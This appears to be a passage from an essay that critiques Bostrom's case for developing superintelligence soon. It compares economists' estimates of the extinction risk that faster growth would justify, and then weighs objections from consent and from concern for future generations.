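Economists have asked a similar question about wealth. In *The AI Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2024) of Stanford asks when faster growth from AI would justify a risk of extinction. The figures below come from the 2023 working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma*, and from *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026). Jones assumes that AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and the Growiec and Prettner figures are based on an assumed rise from 1.75% to 30%.

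The answers depend on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. When risk aversion is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When it is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however rich people become.

| Risk aversion | Jones: faster growth | Jones: faster growth and half the death rate | Growiec and Prettner: faster growth |
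|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | Not given | Not given | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | Not given |

(The text of Growiec and Prettner's paper misprints the 0.28% as 0.0028%.)

When AI only makes people richer, the tolerable risk is much lower if well-being has a ceiling. Extra years of life are not limited in this way, because a person can enjoy each one without getting richer. This is why Jones's cutoff at a risk aversion of 2 rises from 4.9% to 29% when AI also halves the death rate, and why Bostrom, who counts years of life, gets such high figures.

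The gap between 4.9% and 0.001% has a different cause, the value placed on life. Jones uses standard estimates for the United States to value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. With a risk aversion of 2, this means Americans already have six-sevenths of the greatest possible well-being. Growiec and Prettner, judging by their results, set today's consumption at about 47,000 times the level at which life is worth nothing. This implies that people already have almost all the well-being they could ever have, and that a year of life is worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption, which is very hard to believe. If their model used Jones's value of life, the tolerable risk would be about 8%.

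### Patients who refuse

Russell's complaint about consent also applies to the surgery comparison, since a heart patient decides only for themselves. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, but Bostrom also has no survey showing that they would accept 20%.

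A reader of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that, under its analysis, a social planner makes the decision about surgery and the patient's wishes are ignored. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably has the final say, and that working out the tradeoffs can help them choose. He added that one can study the consequences of a decision without settling who should make it.

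This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a favourable result wouldn't replace consent. A vote to wait would also harm people, since some of those now dying might lose their only chance of a cure. They would have a serious complaint, though most people think killing someone is worse than failing to develop a cure in time.

### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's models count only people who are alive now. Today's deaths don't threaten humanity's survival, because births outnumber them, but extinction would be permanent. Another reader pointed out that any earlier generation that reasoned this way would have risked extinction for a slim chance of immortality. If people in 1900 had taken a 25% risk of extinction for a 1% chance of living 1,400 years, their gamble would have passed Bostrom's first test, and there would have been a 25% chance that nobody alive today was ever born.

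In 2003 Bostrom argued that if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. He says that counting only existing people may be one part of a more plausible view, though he doesn't claim it is the correct view. He considers it useful to study one part at a time.

Häggström calls the paper's statement of this limit a kind of "deniability clause". He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish the case for existing people first, even though policymakers might act on it before he addresses the rest. The worry about how people will read the paper is reasonable. Jack Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, headed his summary of it in the newsletter *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

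Concern for future people is a better reason to delay superintelligence than to give it up forever, because they could benefit from longer lives too. Jones calculates that if the choice is now or never, a planner who counted every generation equally would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double everyone's lifespan permanently. If 50 years of research could reduce the risk from 50% to 1%, the same planner should wait, since only people who died during those 50 years would miss the longer life.
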